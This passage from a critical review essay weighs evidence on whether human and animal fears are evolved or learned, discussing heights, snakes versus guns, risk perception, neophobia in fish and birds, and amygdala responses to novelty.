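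The timing of the fear is another difficulty. Of the 94 people who feared heights at 18 and had also answered the questions at 11, 76 had not been afraid at 11. If some people never outgrow the fear, it should be more continuous. The questions changed between the two ages, which may account for some of the difference. Defenders can also reply that stress revived a fear from infancy, but that depends on there having been an early fear. Poulton and Menzies assume that nearly all the children had been afraid of heights soon after they began to crawl, and they cite the visual cliff as some of their strongest evidence. If Adolph, Kretch and LoBue are right, the visual cliff shows avoidance, and the early fear still has to be demonstrated.

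Even if infants do become afraid, whether the fear is innate is debatable. Poulton and Menzies's definition allows for ordinary background experience such as crawling, and excludes only learning that links heights with harm. The infants who drove carts in Dahl's study fit that definition, since they became wary without falling. But they also had to learn something relevant, namely how the surroundings appear to move when the infants themselves move.

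### Caution that depends on skill

The infant results don't fit either account of evolved caution. A narrow prior about heights should keep infants cautious at an edge once they start walking, but their caution did not carry over. General uncertainty aversion should make new walkers the most hesitant, since they know the least about what their bodies can do, but they were the least hesitant.

Crawlers and walkers learn caution that is specific to a posture but not to heights. Infants also hesitate at a waterbed, feel its surface and refuse to walk on it, though waterbeds did not exist when humans evolved. Adolph and Schmuckler think that infants learn to compare a surface with their own current abilities, and that they can learn this without falling or practicing at edges. Infants may have evolved an urge to explore and an ability to learn from exploring, but no expectation about cliffs.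 Chicks and goats, which walk almost from birth, cannot wait for such learning and seem to need much less of it.

This kind of caution can extend to new hazards, as long as an infant can detect the danger by looking and touching. But it lags behind each new skill, so Adolph recommends that parents and designers take the most care when a child has just learned a new way to move.

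## Fear of guns, electricity, cars and other modern hazards

A toddler can feel a waterbed give way but can't feel that an electrical outlet is dangerous until it delivers a shock. Seligman thought people were poorly prepared for hazards like outlets. Psychologists have since compared ancestral and modern threats by measuring how long a learned fear lasts, how fast people spot a threat, how much they sweat at a picture of it and how frightening they say it is. On most of these measures, people do not respond more strongly to ancestral threats.

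### Conditioning with outlets and guns

Most experiments on conditioned fear of snakes used flowers or mushrooms as the comparison, so culture could explain their results. Pictures of modern threats are a fairer comparison because adults also know that guns and electricity can kill. If only knowledge of the danger matters, a learned fear of a gun should last as long as a learned fear of a snake.

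In 1981, Hugdahl and Kärker gave one group of volunteers shocks with pictures of snakes and spiders, another with pictures of electrical outlets and a third with geometric shapes. Responses to the snakes and spiders took longest to extinguish. This is surprising if culture explains the effect, since people know that outlets give shocks and snakes do not. In 1986, Edwin Cook, Robert Hodes and Peter Lang also reported that responses to snakes and spiders persisted longer than responses to guns. But most early experiments on preparedness gave positive results, and later ones have done so much less often.

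An outlet is also dangerous only to someone who touches it, whereas a gun aimed at the viewer is an immediate threat. In 2007 Anders Flykt, Francisco Esteves and Ohman conditioned some people to fear snakes and others to fear guns, then masked the pictures during extinction. The learned responses to both snakes and guns survived masking, but only when the snakes and guns in the pictures faced the viewer. Ohman and Mineka had treated responses to masked pictures as evidence of a module for ancestral threats, so the result with guns fits poorly with their view. In *Subjective and psychophysiological response to pictures of ancestral and modern threats*, Štolhoferová, Hladíková and colleagues (2026) accept that responses to modern threats can survive masking, but consider such effects somewhat stronger and more reliable for ancestral threats.

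The module is also supposed to be unaffected by conscious thought. Luck, Patterson and Lipp (2020), in *“Prepared” fear or socio-cultural learning?*, tested this with instructed extinction, telling people after conditioning that no more shocks will come. This instruction abolishes a learned response to a neutral picture, but earlier experiments had suggested that it left responses to snakes and spiders intact. Those experiments had used separate groups of people for threatening and neutral pictures, so Luck and colleagues compared different kinds of picture within the same person.

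In the first experiment, the instruction eliminated learned fear of pointed guns. In the second, the researchers found some signs that fear of snakes and spiders persisted after the instruction, but the evidence was inconclusive. In the third, they compared the animals with guns directly. The instruction reduced the response to both, and they found no difference between the two.

Luck and colleagues take this as support for a sociocultural explanation of preparedness, but that conclusion goes further than the experiments do. The results suggest that a volunteer's response to a snake picture depends on expecting a shock, which counts against an encapsulated module. They do not show how the response originated, because even an evolved fear could subside when people are credibly told they are safe. Reassurance also seldom cures a phobia, so a mild response that disappears when volunteers are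 told they are safe may be a poor model of the phobias Seligman wanted to explain.

In *Snakes vs. Guns*, Shapouri and Martin (2021) reviewed the studies that compare ancestral with modern threats and judged the conditioning results far from conclusive. They also looked at illusory correlation, the tendency to overestimate how often something unpleasant follows a frightening picture. People showed this bias for both kinds of threat.

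### Finding and remembering threats

In 2006 Isabelle Blanchette had adults search grids of pictures for snakes and spiders and for modern threats such as guns and syringes. According to Štolhoferová and colleagues, the modern threats captured attention just as effectively. Shapouri and Martin tentatively conclude from their review that people react faster to modern threats than to ancestral ones, the opposite of what the fear module theory predicts. However, some experiments have found an advantage for ancestral threats or no difference.

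Adults may find guns quickly because they have learned that guns matter. *Attention to snakes not fear of snakes* (Sotala, 2020) quotes a similar proposal, that all threats attract attention but ancestral ones do so without learning. If so, infants are better to test than adults, who have had decades to learn about guns. *The “what” and “where” of the threat superiority effect in children’s memory* (Lhoste, Bonin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which nine-month-olds listened to threatening sounds. Ancestral sounds slowed their hearts more than modern ones did, and made them blink harder when startled. By the age of five, children in another study found ancestral and modern threats equally quickly when both were equally familiar. These results are as expected if the proposal is right, but the two studies used such different methods that together they provide little evidence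 of a developmental sequence.

Comparing snakes with guns also means comparing a living thing with an object, so any difference might come from a general tendency to respond to animals. Lhoste and colleagues say that, as far as they know, every earlier study had this problem. An experiment cited by Štolhoferová and colleagues provides some evidence for such a tendency. Unpleasant pictures of living things, masked after 40 milliseconds, produced stronger skin conductance responses than unpleasant pictures of objects.

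To avoid the problem, Lhoste and colleagues used natural hazards such as a tornado as their ancestral threats. They had 88 children aged 5 to 10 play matching-pairs games on a tablet, then unexpectedly asked them to name as many of the pictures as they could. In the game with six modern threats and six natural hazards, the children recalled 17% of the modern threats and 12% of the natural hazards. They remembered the locations of both equally well. The children had rated the two sets as equally dangerous, so perceived danger does not explain the difference in recall.

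The drawings may partly explain the children's result. Those of modern threats were visually simpler, and adults agreed more on what to call them, although the children named both sets about equally well. Adults who played a similar game with the same pictures showed no difference in recall.

Natural hazards may also be poor examples of ancestral threats. In the other two games, the children recalled 15% of both the natural hazards and the harmless scenery, but 34% of the dangerous animals and 22% of the harmless ones. They might therefore have recalled snakes better than guns in a game that included both. In 2011 Wilson and colleagues found that adults remembered the locations of ancestral threats, such as dangerous animals, better than those of weapons, but the difference between animals and objects could also explain that result.

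Brain imaging separates the two kinds of threat more clearly. Shapouri (2023), in *Ecological Threats to Human Survival*, describes a common pattern in which modern threats produce more activity in the cortex and ancestral threats produce more in deeper structures. But *Evolutionary and Modern Image Content Differentially Influence the Processing of Emotional Pictures* (Dhum, Herwig and colleagues, 2017) found that ancestral threats produced stronger activity in several regions of the cortex as well as in the amygdala and thalamus. The brain also processes animals and tools partly in different areas even when neither is dangerous, so a difference in how it responds to snakes and guns is weak evidence of a system for ancestral threats.

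### Sweating at heights, snakes, guns and disease

Few experiments have compared more than one ancestral threat with more than one modern one. Štolhoferová and colleagues did so in the Czech Republic, using photographs of venomous snakes, heights, firearms and airborne disease. They count airborne disease as modern because large epidemics of it require cities and long-distance travel. They analysed the responses of 119 adults, about 30 for each kind of threat. Four in five were women, and the median age was 23.

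Each participant saw 28 photographs of one kind of threat, alternating with 28 photographs of leaves. Each photograph stayed on the screen for five seconds, and the next appeared only when the person's sweating had roughly returned to its earlier level. Sensors on two fingers recorded skin resistance (the inverse of skin conductance), which falls when a person sweats. Participants received no shocks, so the experiment measured their existing reactions, not how easily they learn new ones. Afterwards, they rated from 1 to 7 how much fear each threatening picture caused.

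| Pictures | Probability of a response | Average size of a response (kilohms) | Average fear rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heights | 0.420 | 20.74 | 2.79 |
| Venomous snakes | 0.203 | 12.24 | 3.41 |
| Firearms | 0.188 | 11.23 | 3.16 |
| Airborne disease | 0.156 | 9.80 | 2.57 |
| Leaves | 0.122 | 9.79 | not rated |

All four kinds of threat produced responses more often than the leaves did. Heights produced more frequent and larger responses than each of the other threats. Snakes, firearms and disease did not differ reliably from one another in the frequency or size of responses.

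Average responses to snakes and firearms differed by only about one kilohm. Responses to snakes were reliably larger than responses to leaves, and responses to firearms were not, but this does not show that people responded more strongly to snakes than to firearms. Ohman and Mineka made the mistake of drawing this kind of inference from Cook's conditioning data.

Press accounts nevertheless reported a general advantage for ancestral threats. A press release carried by Scimex, *Are you more afraid of modern or ancestral threats?* (2026), correctly says that both kinds of threat can make people sweat, but adds that heights and snakes "trigger greater skin resistance responses" than modern threats. Neuroscience News (2026) called reactions to firearms and disease less intense, and The Medical Republic headlined its article *Guns are scary, snakes are scarier*. Štolhoferová and colleagues themselves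 write of a slight advantage for ancestral threats, so journalists did not invent this reading. The average response probability is 0.31 for the two ancestral categories and 0.17 for the two modern ones, but nearly all of that gap comes from heights.

The experiment also does not show that people respond equally to snakes and guns. With about 30 people per group, it could easily have missed a modest difference. Each person saw only one kind of threat, so the groups may have differed in how easily their members sweat, although every group saw the same leaves.

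The choice of photographs probably mattered too. The pictures of heights were taken looking down, and some put the viewer in the scene by showing the tips of a pair of shoes at the edge. The snakes were not attacking. Only some of the guns pointed at the camera, and five were not in anyone's hands. Flykt's results with pointed guns suggest that responses would have been stronger if every gun had faced the viewer. The comparison with leaves also favours the threats, because each leaf appeared alone on a plain grey background, and even a photograph of a busy market might have produced more sweating than that.

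Personal experience is another possible influence. Štolhoferová and colleagues point out that firearms are uncommon in the Czech Republic, while everyone there has stood somewhere high. They collected the data towards the end of the COVID-19 pandemic, when people had grown used to seeing masks.

People's reports of fear did not match their sweating very well. Snakes received the highest average fear rating, yet pictures of heights made people sweat twice as often as pictures of snakes. For heights, firearms and disease, people were more likely to sweat at the pictures they rated as more frightening. The researchers found no such relationship for snakes and suggest that unconscious processing has more influence on reactions to them.

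A simpler explanation may be that all 28 snakes were vipers or their close relatives, which left less variety for the ratings to reflect. In an earlier experiment by the same group, with a much wider range of snakes, average fear ratings and average responses correlated at 0.77. In the new experiment, people who scored higher on a questionnaire about fear of snakes did show larger responses to the snake pictures, with a correlation of 0.42. That was the only reliable result among many such correlations, so it could be due to chance.

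The timing of the responses does not support a fast system for ancestral threats either. Only the disease pictures produced reliably quicker responses than the leaves, by about a third of a second. But sweating is too slow and variable to reveal differences of a few hundredths of a second, the scale on which the fear module is supposed to work.

### Ratings of imagined dangers

In *Human emotional evaluation of ancestral and modern threats* (Peléšková, Polák and colleagues, 2024), participants reported more fear of modern threats than of ancestral or pandemic ones. The participants, 660 Czech-speaking adults, rated 60 one-line descriptions of situations for fear, disgust and anger on a scale from 1 to 7. The situations chosen to evoke fear involved ancestral threats (snakes or heights), modern threats (cars or electricity) or a pandemic. The average fear rating was 4.82 for modern threats,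 4.33 for ancestral ones and 3.93 for pandemic ones.

*Imprint of ancestral and modern threats in human mind* (Landová, Polák and colleagues, 2025) found the same order among 1,240 people, and the gap between modern and ancestral threats was highly reliable. However, 629 of these people had already taken part in the earlier survey, so this is not an independent replication.

The wording of the situations probably explains part of the gap. One ancestral item reads, "I'm camping in nature and see a snake slithering near my tent." In the modern items, one driver is losing control of a car on an icy road, and another has lost consciousness while a passenger looks on. The snake will probably go away, but the cars are about to crash. The ratings therefore compare specific situations, and one in which a cobra has just bitten someone might have scored higher than all of these. The averages also depend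 on which items were kept, because the researchers dropped 17 of their original 77 descriptions for causing weak emotions or the wrong ones.

Even so, the ratings refute a strong version of the claim that people are poor at fearing modern hazards. Someone who imagines a skidding car can be frightened without an evolved expectation about cars. They only need to understand that the car may crash and hurt them, and human ancestors certainly had reason to fear injury.

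The same surveys provide some evidence about how specific fear is. Peléšková and colleagues grouped situations by whether people's fear ratings for them rose and fell together. Situations with snakes formed their own group, while most of the other frightening situations fell into a single group, whatever their evolutionary age. Landová and colleagues found that people's general emotional sensitivity accounted for about 21% of the variation in fear ratings, the largest share they could explain. Differences between specific kinds of fear accounted for about 2%. People evidently differ far more in how fearful they are overall than in which kind of danger they fear most, though fear of snakes is partly separate, which could be due to either evolution or culture.

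Disgust seems less adaptable than fear. The researchers had expected situations involving toxic chemicals or radioactivity to disgust people, as spoiled food and dirty toilets do. In the 2024 survey, these modern situations averaged 3.17 for disgust, compared with 4.41 for the ancestral ones. But the modern situations averaged 3.90 for fear and 4.43 for anger, so contamination alarmed people even when it did not look or smell like anything their ancestors had needed to avoid.

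Peléšková and colleagues also invited people to name fears that the survey had missed. The most common answers were war (112 people), harm to family or loved ones (110) and their own future (81). The war in Ukraine was under way at the time, and some people mentioned nuclear weapons. These answers fit relevance detection, which the researchers favour over the fear module. They also suggest that snakes, guns and cars, the stock examples in this literature, may not be what people worry about most.

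### Phobias, ratings and deaths

Phobia surveys seem to contradict the ratings. Peléšková and colleagues cite figures of 2.6% for snake phobia and 1.1% for phobic fear of driving, even though, on the death figures they use, road accidents kill roughly 9 to 16 times as many people worldwide as snakes do. If the two phobias were proportional to deaths, driving phobia would be roughly 20 to 40 times more common than it is, relative to snake phobia. This calculation is crude because the two phobia figures come from different surveys, but no plausible correction would remove so large a gap.

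The figures mostly do not contradict each other, because they measure different things. People who rate their fear of an imagined skid are rating how frightening an imminent crash would be. A phobia has to be lasting and excessive, so someone who dreads skidding but drives calmly to work every morning does not have one. Someone who becomes afraid of cars after a serious crash may also be diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder instead of a phobia.

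Death statistics depend on people's precautions as well as their exposure. A low toll may result from fear, if people avoid cliffs because cliffs frighten them. But a high toll doesn't show a lack of fear, since most people who are nervous about traffic still have to travel. Skin responses measure a few seconds of arousal at a photograph, which poses no danger to the viewer.

Opportunities to unlearn a fear probably also affect which phobias are common. A nervous driver who keeps driving has many such opportunities, while a city dweller who fears snakes can easily avoid them for life. Snake phobias could therefore be more common than driving phobias even if people learned both fears equally easily, so phobia surveys are a poor measure of how readily people learn to fear a hazard.

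### Dread and the unknown

Some modern hazards frighten the public a great deal. In the late 1970s the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. One group came from the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, another was made up of college students, and a third was made up of 15 experts on risk assessment. The table gives their ranks for five modern hazards, with 1 as the riskiest.

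| Hazard | League members | Students | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Handguns | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Electric power (non-nuclear) | 18 | 19 | 9 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 7 |

Neither group of lay people underrated cars or guns by much, although Seligman's examples might suggest they would. They ranked electricity much lower than the experts did. They disagreed with the experts most strikingly about radiation, which they considered extremely risky from a reactor but much less so from an X-ray machine.

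To find out why, the researchers had people rate hazards on qualities such as whether exposure is voluntary, whether an accident could kill many people at once and how well scientists understand the danger. Most of these qualities varied along two dimensions. Slovic called the first dread risk, which is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. He called the second unknown risk, which is high for hazards that are new, poorly understood, impossible to observe or slow to cause harm. Nuclear power scored high on both, and cars scored fairly low on both. The experts' judgements followed estimates of annual deaths much more closely than lay people's did.

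In 2016 Katherine Fox-Glassman and Elke Weber repeated one of the original studies with Americans recruited online and found broadly the same two dimensions. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg has objected that the dimensions explain risk judgements so well mainly because the researchers analysed group averages, and that they explain much less of the variation between individuals. The same objection applies to the link between unpredictability and fear in *Understanding animal fears*. Averages still help explain why a society fears one technology more than another, which was Slovic's main question.

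These findings only partly support general uncertainty aversion. Slovic found that dread predicted people's judgements better than unknown risk did, whereas unknown risk should be the best predictor if people feared hazards simply because they didn't understand them. Respondents considered microwave ovens and water fluoridation poorly understood but dreaded neither. Handguns are familiar and still ranked near the top. People seem to fear catastrophes they cannot control most, and novelty mainly adds to that fear rather than creating it.

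People also judge a harm more severely when other people have caused it. Peléšková and colleagues cite experiments in which participants rated nuclear power more negatively than solar power despite identical information about the risks. Participants also judged the deaths of the same number of birds as worse when humans were to blame than when nature was. Similarly, Shapouri reports that people found pictures of technological disasters more unpleasant than pictures of natural ones, though slightly less arousing. Natural disasters kill more people, but he did not measure how severe the disasters in the pictures were, so the technological ones may have looked worse.

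Part of the fear of technology recorded in surveys may therefore be anger at whoever is responsible. In the Czech survey by Landová and colleagues, a few situations with snakes or heights received unusually high anger ratings, and in each one a person had caused the danger. People can also rank a hazard as risky without being afraid of it. For example, someone can put nuclear power at the top of a list of risks and still walk past a power station without their heart rate rising.

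Slovic's nuclear example also cannot separate the effect of novelty from that of dread, because reactors were new and people also associated them with the atomic bomb. Measuring how much caution novelty alone produces requires studying unfamiliar objects that have no reputation for catastrophe.

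## Fear of novelty in animals and people

Biologists have measured neophobia, an animal's caution towards things that are new to it, since the 1950s, often by putting a strange object, such as an egg carton, beside an animal's food and timing how long the animal takes to eat. Egg cartons were never a danger to the animal's ancestors, so hesitation beside one is better evidence of general uncertainty aversion than a person's dread of nuclear reactors, although it is hard to know why the animal hesitates.

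### How researchers measure neophobia

In *Fear of the new?*, Szabo and Ringler (2022) tested 22 captive tokay geckos in the three usual ways. To test fear of new food, they offered each gecko either a cricket (its normal food) or an insect it had not eaten for at least a year. To test fear of new objects, they offered a cricket alone, beside a plastic leaf that had been in the enclosure for five days, or beside a piece of cardboard the gecko had never seen. To test fear of new places, they put the gecko in a box inside an unfamiliar tank, opened the lid and timed how long it took to climb out.

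The plastic leaf is needed as a control because any object in the way might slow a gecko's attack. Only a longer delay beside the cardboard than beside the leaf suggests a fear of novelty. The test of new places had no such control, so a gecko that stayed in its box may have feared the tank or just been comfortable where it was.

An animal may also be slow to approach food because it isn't hungry. *Behavioral flexibility in an invasive bird is independent of other behaviors* timed how long grackles took to land on a table with and without an unfamiliar object, such as a camera. The birds often failed to come at all, with or without the object, and the object made no significant difference. Motivation can also hide fear or make it seem to decline. In *Physiological and behavioral responses of house sparrows to repeated stressors*, several days of stress made sparrows quicker to feed both near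 new objects and when no new object was there, so the change may not have been a loss of fear.

*Constitutive gene expression differs in three brain regions important for cognition* describes a more convincing test. House sparrows that had gone without food overnight all ate in every control trial, but several refused to eat in several of the trials with a new object at the dish. The object's position also matters. In *Energy Reserves, Information Need and a Pinch of Personality Determine Decision-Making*, researchers measured blue tits' attraction to novelty by putting a new object on an ordinary perch, and their avoidance of novelty by putting one beside the feeder. A bird can ignore an object on a perch, but it has to go near one beside the feeder to eat.

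*Spatial neophobia is still not correlated with object neophobia* found no significant correlation between house sparrows' caution toward new objects and their caution in new spaces, and none of the correlations reached 0.4. If the birds had a single general aversion to novelty, those that hesitated at new objects should also have hesitated in new spaces. Birds that were slow to approach a new object were also slow to feed near it (a correlation of 0.95), and birds that were slow to enter a new space were slow to feed there (0.73). Sparrows may therefore have separate kinds of caution for objects and spaces, although a small study could miss a modest link between them.

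### Danger makes fish wary of new things

The best evidence for general caution comes from fish. The skin of many species contains alarm cues, chemicals that leak into the water when a predator wounds the fish and that frighten others of its kind. Researchers can add these chemicals to a tank to make it seem dangerous without giving the fish any information about a particular predator.

Grant Brown, Maud Ferrari and colleagues exposed young convict cichlids and wood frog tadpoles to alarm cues repeatedly for several days. Afterwards, the animals reacted fearfully to the smells of species they had never met, while those kept in safe conditions did not.

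In *Living in a risky world*, Ferrari, McCormick and colleagues (2015) then examined whether such caution comes with better survival. They caught young whitetail damselfish near the Great Barrier Reef as the fish were moving from the open ocean to the reef, when predators eat 60–90% of them. They added either alarm cues or plain seawater to the fish's tanks three times a day for four days. When they later added the smell of an unfamiliar predator, fish that had been exposed to alarm cues ate and moved less. Fish that had received only seawater responded no more to the smell than to seawater.

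The researchers also put groups of four damselfish in outdoor pools with one predator for 22 hours, either a lizardfish, which ambushes its prey, or a moonwrasse, which chases it. More fish from the dangerous tanks survived against both predators. Ferrari, McCormick and colleagues (2015), in *Background level of risk and the survival of predator-naive prey*, found the same advantage among young reef fish in the wild. Training fish to recognise a predator also improved their survival, and the two benefits did not interact, so a dangerous background seems to help even fish that have already learned about a predator.

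These results don't prove that neophobia itself saves fish, because the alarm cues changed the damselfish in other ways. Fish from the dangerous tanks reacted about 60% faster when an object dropped into the water, and faster reactions alone could explain why more of them survived.

In *Background predation risk induces anxiety-like behaviour and predator neophobia in zebrafish*, Thapa, Salahinejad and colleagues (2024) tested adults from a strain that had lived in laboratories for generations. They gave the fish 15 doses of either alarm cues or water over five days. A day later, they put 60 of the fish, one at a time, into a tank of a different size and shape and filmed each for eight minutes. Fish given alarm cues swam less, spent more time at the bottom and took longer to reach the top, all signs of fear in zebrafish. Over the eight minutes, both groups came to spend less time at the bottom,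 but only the fish given water began to swim more.

In another experiment, Thapa and colleagues gave 80 fish half an hour to get used to the new tank before adding either water or the smell of rainbow trout. Before the smell was added, fish from the two backgrounds behaved alike, so those from the dangerous background were not just permanently nervous. Fish from the dangerous background became much more fearful when given the trout smell than when given water. Fish from the safe background reacted the same way to the trout smell as to water.

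### Whether the fish fear novelty or predators

Trout eat smaller fish, so danger might have awakened a dormant response specific to predators. This would be a form of selective sensitisation, which Lovibond proposed to explain conditioned responses to snakes. The new tank is some evidence against it, since a tank is not a predator. Better evidence comes from tests that Ferrari and colleagues ran on damselfish before exposing them to alarm cues. Newly caught fish responded about equally to the smells of a predator, a harmless fish and almond extract, but not to seawater. Fish that had spent ten days in the laboratory without danger ignored all of them.

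The newly caught reef fish seem to have feared new smells in general, since they responded to almonds and none of their ancestral threats smells of almonds. The researchers did not repeat the almond test after the alarm-cue treatment, so it is an inference that four days of alarm cues produce an equally broad fear.

How long this caution lasts depends on the pattern of danger as well as its intensity. In *The propensity for re-triggered predation fear in a prey fish*, Crane, Feyten and colleagues (2020) gave each wild-caught guppy either nine weak doses of alarm cues, one weak dose, or one strong dose equal to the nine combined. They tested some of the fish with an unfamiliar smell the next day. They left the others alone for a week, then gave them either water or one more weak dose and tested them the following day. The table shows whether the fish responded fearfully to the new smell.

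| Original exposure | Next day | After eight days | After eight days, with a weak dose on day seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine weak doses | Yes | Yes | Yes, more strongly |
| One strong dose | Yes | No | Yes |
| One weak dose | No | No | No |

A single weak dose had no detectable effect on fish with little experience of danger, but it made fish that had once received a strong dose cautious again. Crane and colleagues suggest that repeated danger leads guppies to expect more of it, whereas a single event may not reliably predict future danger. Unpredictable danger also strengthens fear of novelty, as Demers, Chivers and colleagues (2020) found in *Unpredictable risk enhances induced neophobia in northern red-bellied dace*.

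Age can matter too. Joyce, Demers and colleagues (2016), in *Risk-induced neophobia is constrained by ontogeny in juvenile convict cichlids*, found that young cichlids avoided new smells a day after exposure to danger but not three weeks later, and that adult-sized cichlids did not become neophobic at all. But the zebrafish were adults, so this limit does not apply to every species. Experience of danger may begin before birth. In *Embryonic background risk promotes the survival of tadpoles facing surface predators*, researchers added alarm cues to the water around frog eggs twice a day until shortly before hatching. About two weeks after hatching, these tadpoles survived encounters with predators better than those from eggs kept in safe water.

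The fish seem to have a general caution that depends on how dangerous their surroundings have recently been. Neither narrow priors alone nor a constant aversion to the unknown can explain why fish fear almond extract but ignore it in safe tanks. Domjan and Miller's rats behaved similarly when they briefly avoided unfamiliar lights and noises after a shock. A conditional response also limits the losses from caution, which include missed chances to feed, court and defend territory, according to *Microhabitat conditions drive uncertainty of risk and shape neophobic responses*.

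### Dorfman's model of neophobia

*A neuro‐behavioural model of neophobia* (Dorfman, Subach and Scharf, 2026) argues that animals never fear novelty itself, because nothing seems wholly new to them. They compare a new thing with what they already know, and fear it if it is similar enough to something they fear. People likewise see faces or moths in a random inkblot, and someone who met a three-headed dragon would hesitate to approach it mainly because it resembled a large predator.

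The model is based on the mammalian brain. The hippocampus, which is important for memory, is thought to organise experiences into a "cognitive map" by how they relate to one another. The amygdala helps to attach fear to parts of the map. Dorfman and colleagues compare the map to sand and the feared areas to the marks of raindrops. An animal starts life with a few large marks for its innate fears, which are imprecise and might cover, for example, anything long and slithering. Extinction shrinks these marks as the animal meets harmless examples of what it fears. Painful experiences add new marks, and fear generalisation widens them as the animal becomes wary of things that resemble whatever hurt it.

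On this account, how neophobic an animal is depends on four components:

- The number and severity of its past bad experiences.
- Its inborn capacity to learn fears and generalise them.
- The number and strength of its innate fears.
- Its good experiences with things that it initially feared.

Dorfman and colleagues use these components to explain why domesticated rats and birds are less neophobic than wild ones, even when both grow up in the same captive conditions. The animals had no frightening experiences to learn from, so the difference presumably comes from innate fears. But wild animals might equally have inherited a stronger dislike of novelty itself, so this evidence does not favour the model over its rival.

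The model is more useful for designing experiments. City birds are generally less neophobic than rural birds of the same species, and any of the four components could be responsible. Dorfman and colleagues propose raising birds from both populations in a laboratory. If the city birds are still bolder, the difference lies in innate fears under the model. If they are not, researchers should expose both groups to the same unpleasant events. If only the rural birds then become more neophobic, the populations differ in how they learn or generalise fear. If both become equally neophobic, the original difference came from experience. To find out whether good or bad experiences were responsible, researchers could compare how readily wild-caught birds from each population unlearn a fear.

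These experiments would distinguish between the causes of neophobia if the model is right, but hardly any outcome would show that the model is wrong. Testing another of its predictions could show that. Many small nocturnal animals are in more danger under a full moon. If neophobia depends only on the four components, such an animal should be no warier of a new object under a full moon than on a dark night, provided that it is equally motivated to approach. Greater wariness under a full moon would count against the model. Equal motivation would be difficult to ensure, however, because an animal may be less willing to look for food in moonlight whether or not anything new is nearby.

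A more direct test would vary what a new object resembles. In 2001 Russell Greenberg and Claudia Mettke-Hofmann defined neophobia as avoiding something only because it is new to the individual and unlike anything the individual has experienced. If that kind of aversion exists, the strangest objects should cause the most caution. Under the Dorfman model, an object that resembles nothing the animal fears should cause no caution, however strange it is.

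The damselfish are hard for the model to explain, because it is unclear what feared thing almond extract would resemble to them. Dorfman and colleagues could reply that the fish generalise from one alarming chemical to every unfamiliar one. But if the resemblance can be that broad, the model predicts the same behaviour as an aversion to novelty would. To make different predictions, the model needs a measure of similarity fixed before the experiment and a rule for how fear declines as similarity falls.

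### The amygdala's response to new pictures

Brain imaging provides some evidence that novelty matters in its own right. In *The Effect of Threat on Novelty Evoked Amygdala Responses*, Balderston, Schultz and Helmstetter (2013) analysed brain scans of 18 students who looked at new and repeated pictures of snakes and flowers. In an earlier experiment, the amygdala had responded more to new faces than to repeated ones but had shown no such difference for scenes. The researchers therefore expected it to respond to novelty in snakes, which have a long history as a threat, but not in flowers.

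The amygdala responded more to new pictures than to repeated ones, whether they showed snakes or flowers. Its responses to snakes were only slightly stronger than its responses to flowers, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). With so few participants, this does not show that the amygdala responds equally to both. Skin conductance responses were larger for snakes than for flowers and larger for new pictures than for repeated ones. The participants therefore showed both a specific response to snakes and a general response to novelty.

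Before the pictures began, the researchers had given the participants increasingly strong electric shocks as part of another experiment, until each person rated the shock as painful but tolerable. During the scan, participants continuously rated how much they expected another shock, though none came. Balderston and colleagues suggest that in safe conditions the amygdala checks only new things of a kind that has signalled danger before, whereas under threat it checks everything new. That would closely resemble the behaviour of the fish, but the experiment had no safe condition for comparison. The threat of shock also can't be the whole explanation, because the amygdala did not respond to new scenes in the earlier experiment, which used a similar procedure. The researchers suspect that the snakes made the situation feel dangerous, but they also consider simpler explanations, such as that the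 flowers were natural while most of the scenes were artificial.

A stronger amygdala response to new things shows that the brain gives them extra processing, but not that people are afraid of them or find them aversive. Balderston and colleagues cite another study in which new pictures produced more amygdala activity than repeated ones, whether the pictures were pleasant or unpleasant. This fits relevance detection, since a new thing may matter to people until they know whether it is harmful, useful or neither.

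### Unpredictable animals and intolerance of uncertainty

Even a familiar thing can be unpredictable. The Australian researcher Jason Armfield studied this unpredictability in *Understanding animal fears*. He asked 162 students to each rate four of eight animals from 1 to 7 for how much they feared them, how unpredictably the animals moved, and how out of control they would feel in an encounter. The table gives the average ratings, along with how much personal experience the students reported.

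| Animal | Fear | Unpredictability | Uncontrollability | Familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snake | 4.47 | 4.95 | 4.89 | 2.73 |
| Spider | 4.00 | 4.57 | 3.44 | 4.76 |
| Rat | 3.44 | 4.49 | 3.57 | 2.81 |
| Cockroach | 3.00 | 4.16 | 2.71 | 3.99 |
| Duck | 1.67 | 3.37 | 1.84 | 4.40 |
| Guinea pig | 1.52 | 3.41 | 1.73 | 3.16 |
| Cat | 1.51 | 3.22 | 1.71 | 6.11 |
| Rabbit | 1.40 | 3.26 | 1.55 | 4.69 |

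Across these averages, unpredictability accounted for 98% of the variance in fear, uncontrollability for 94% and perceived danger for 87%. Familiarity accounted for only 24%, which was not significant. The students were also more familiar with spiders than with rabbits. If people avoided animals just because they had little experience of them, familiarity should have explained much more of the variance.

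These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem because they describe only eight averages. Armfield chose four animals that people commonly fear and four that they don't. Any quality on which snakes, spiders, rats and cockroaches score higher than pets and ducks will therefore correlate strongly with fear.

The results also change when people are compared with each other. If unpredictability causes fear, students who find spiders especially unpredictable should be especially afraid of them. For the four feared animals, unpredictability explained only about 10–34% of the differences in fear between students, less than danger, disgust or uncontrollability. Uncontrollability explained about 67–77%, but one of the questions about control was whether students thought they might lose control of their own actions, and a person with a strong fear of spiders would probably say yes because of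 that fear.

Ratings cannot show whether such beliefs cause fear or result from it. Armfield cites experiments that provide better evidence of cause. Changing how unpredictable, uncontrollable and dangerous spiders seemed also changed how much people said they feared them. Even if the beliefs do cause fear, evolution could have shaped them, as it could have shaped the expectancies in Davey's account. The students' reported past experiences do little to explain their fears. Armfield asked about six kinds, such as being hurt by the animal or having a frightened parent, and only one of the 48 correlations with fear was significant.

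If people have a general aversion to uncertainty, its strength should vary from person to person. Clinical psychologists study a trait called intolerance of uncertainty, a tendency to be distressed by not knowing what will happen, even when a bad outcome is unlikely. They measure it with questionnaires and have linked it to excessive worry and several anxiety disorders. It could be a general mechanism behind many fears, because someone with a high score might be uneasy about a strange animal, a medical test and a new technology. Landová and colleagues' finding that people differ more in overall emotional sensitivity than in specific fears is compatible with this, though their measure was not limited to uncertainty. But differences between people in this trait do not explain why people in general fear snakes more than rabbits.

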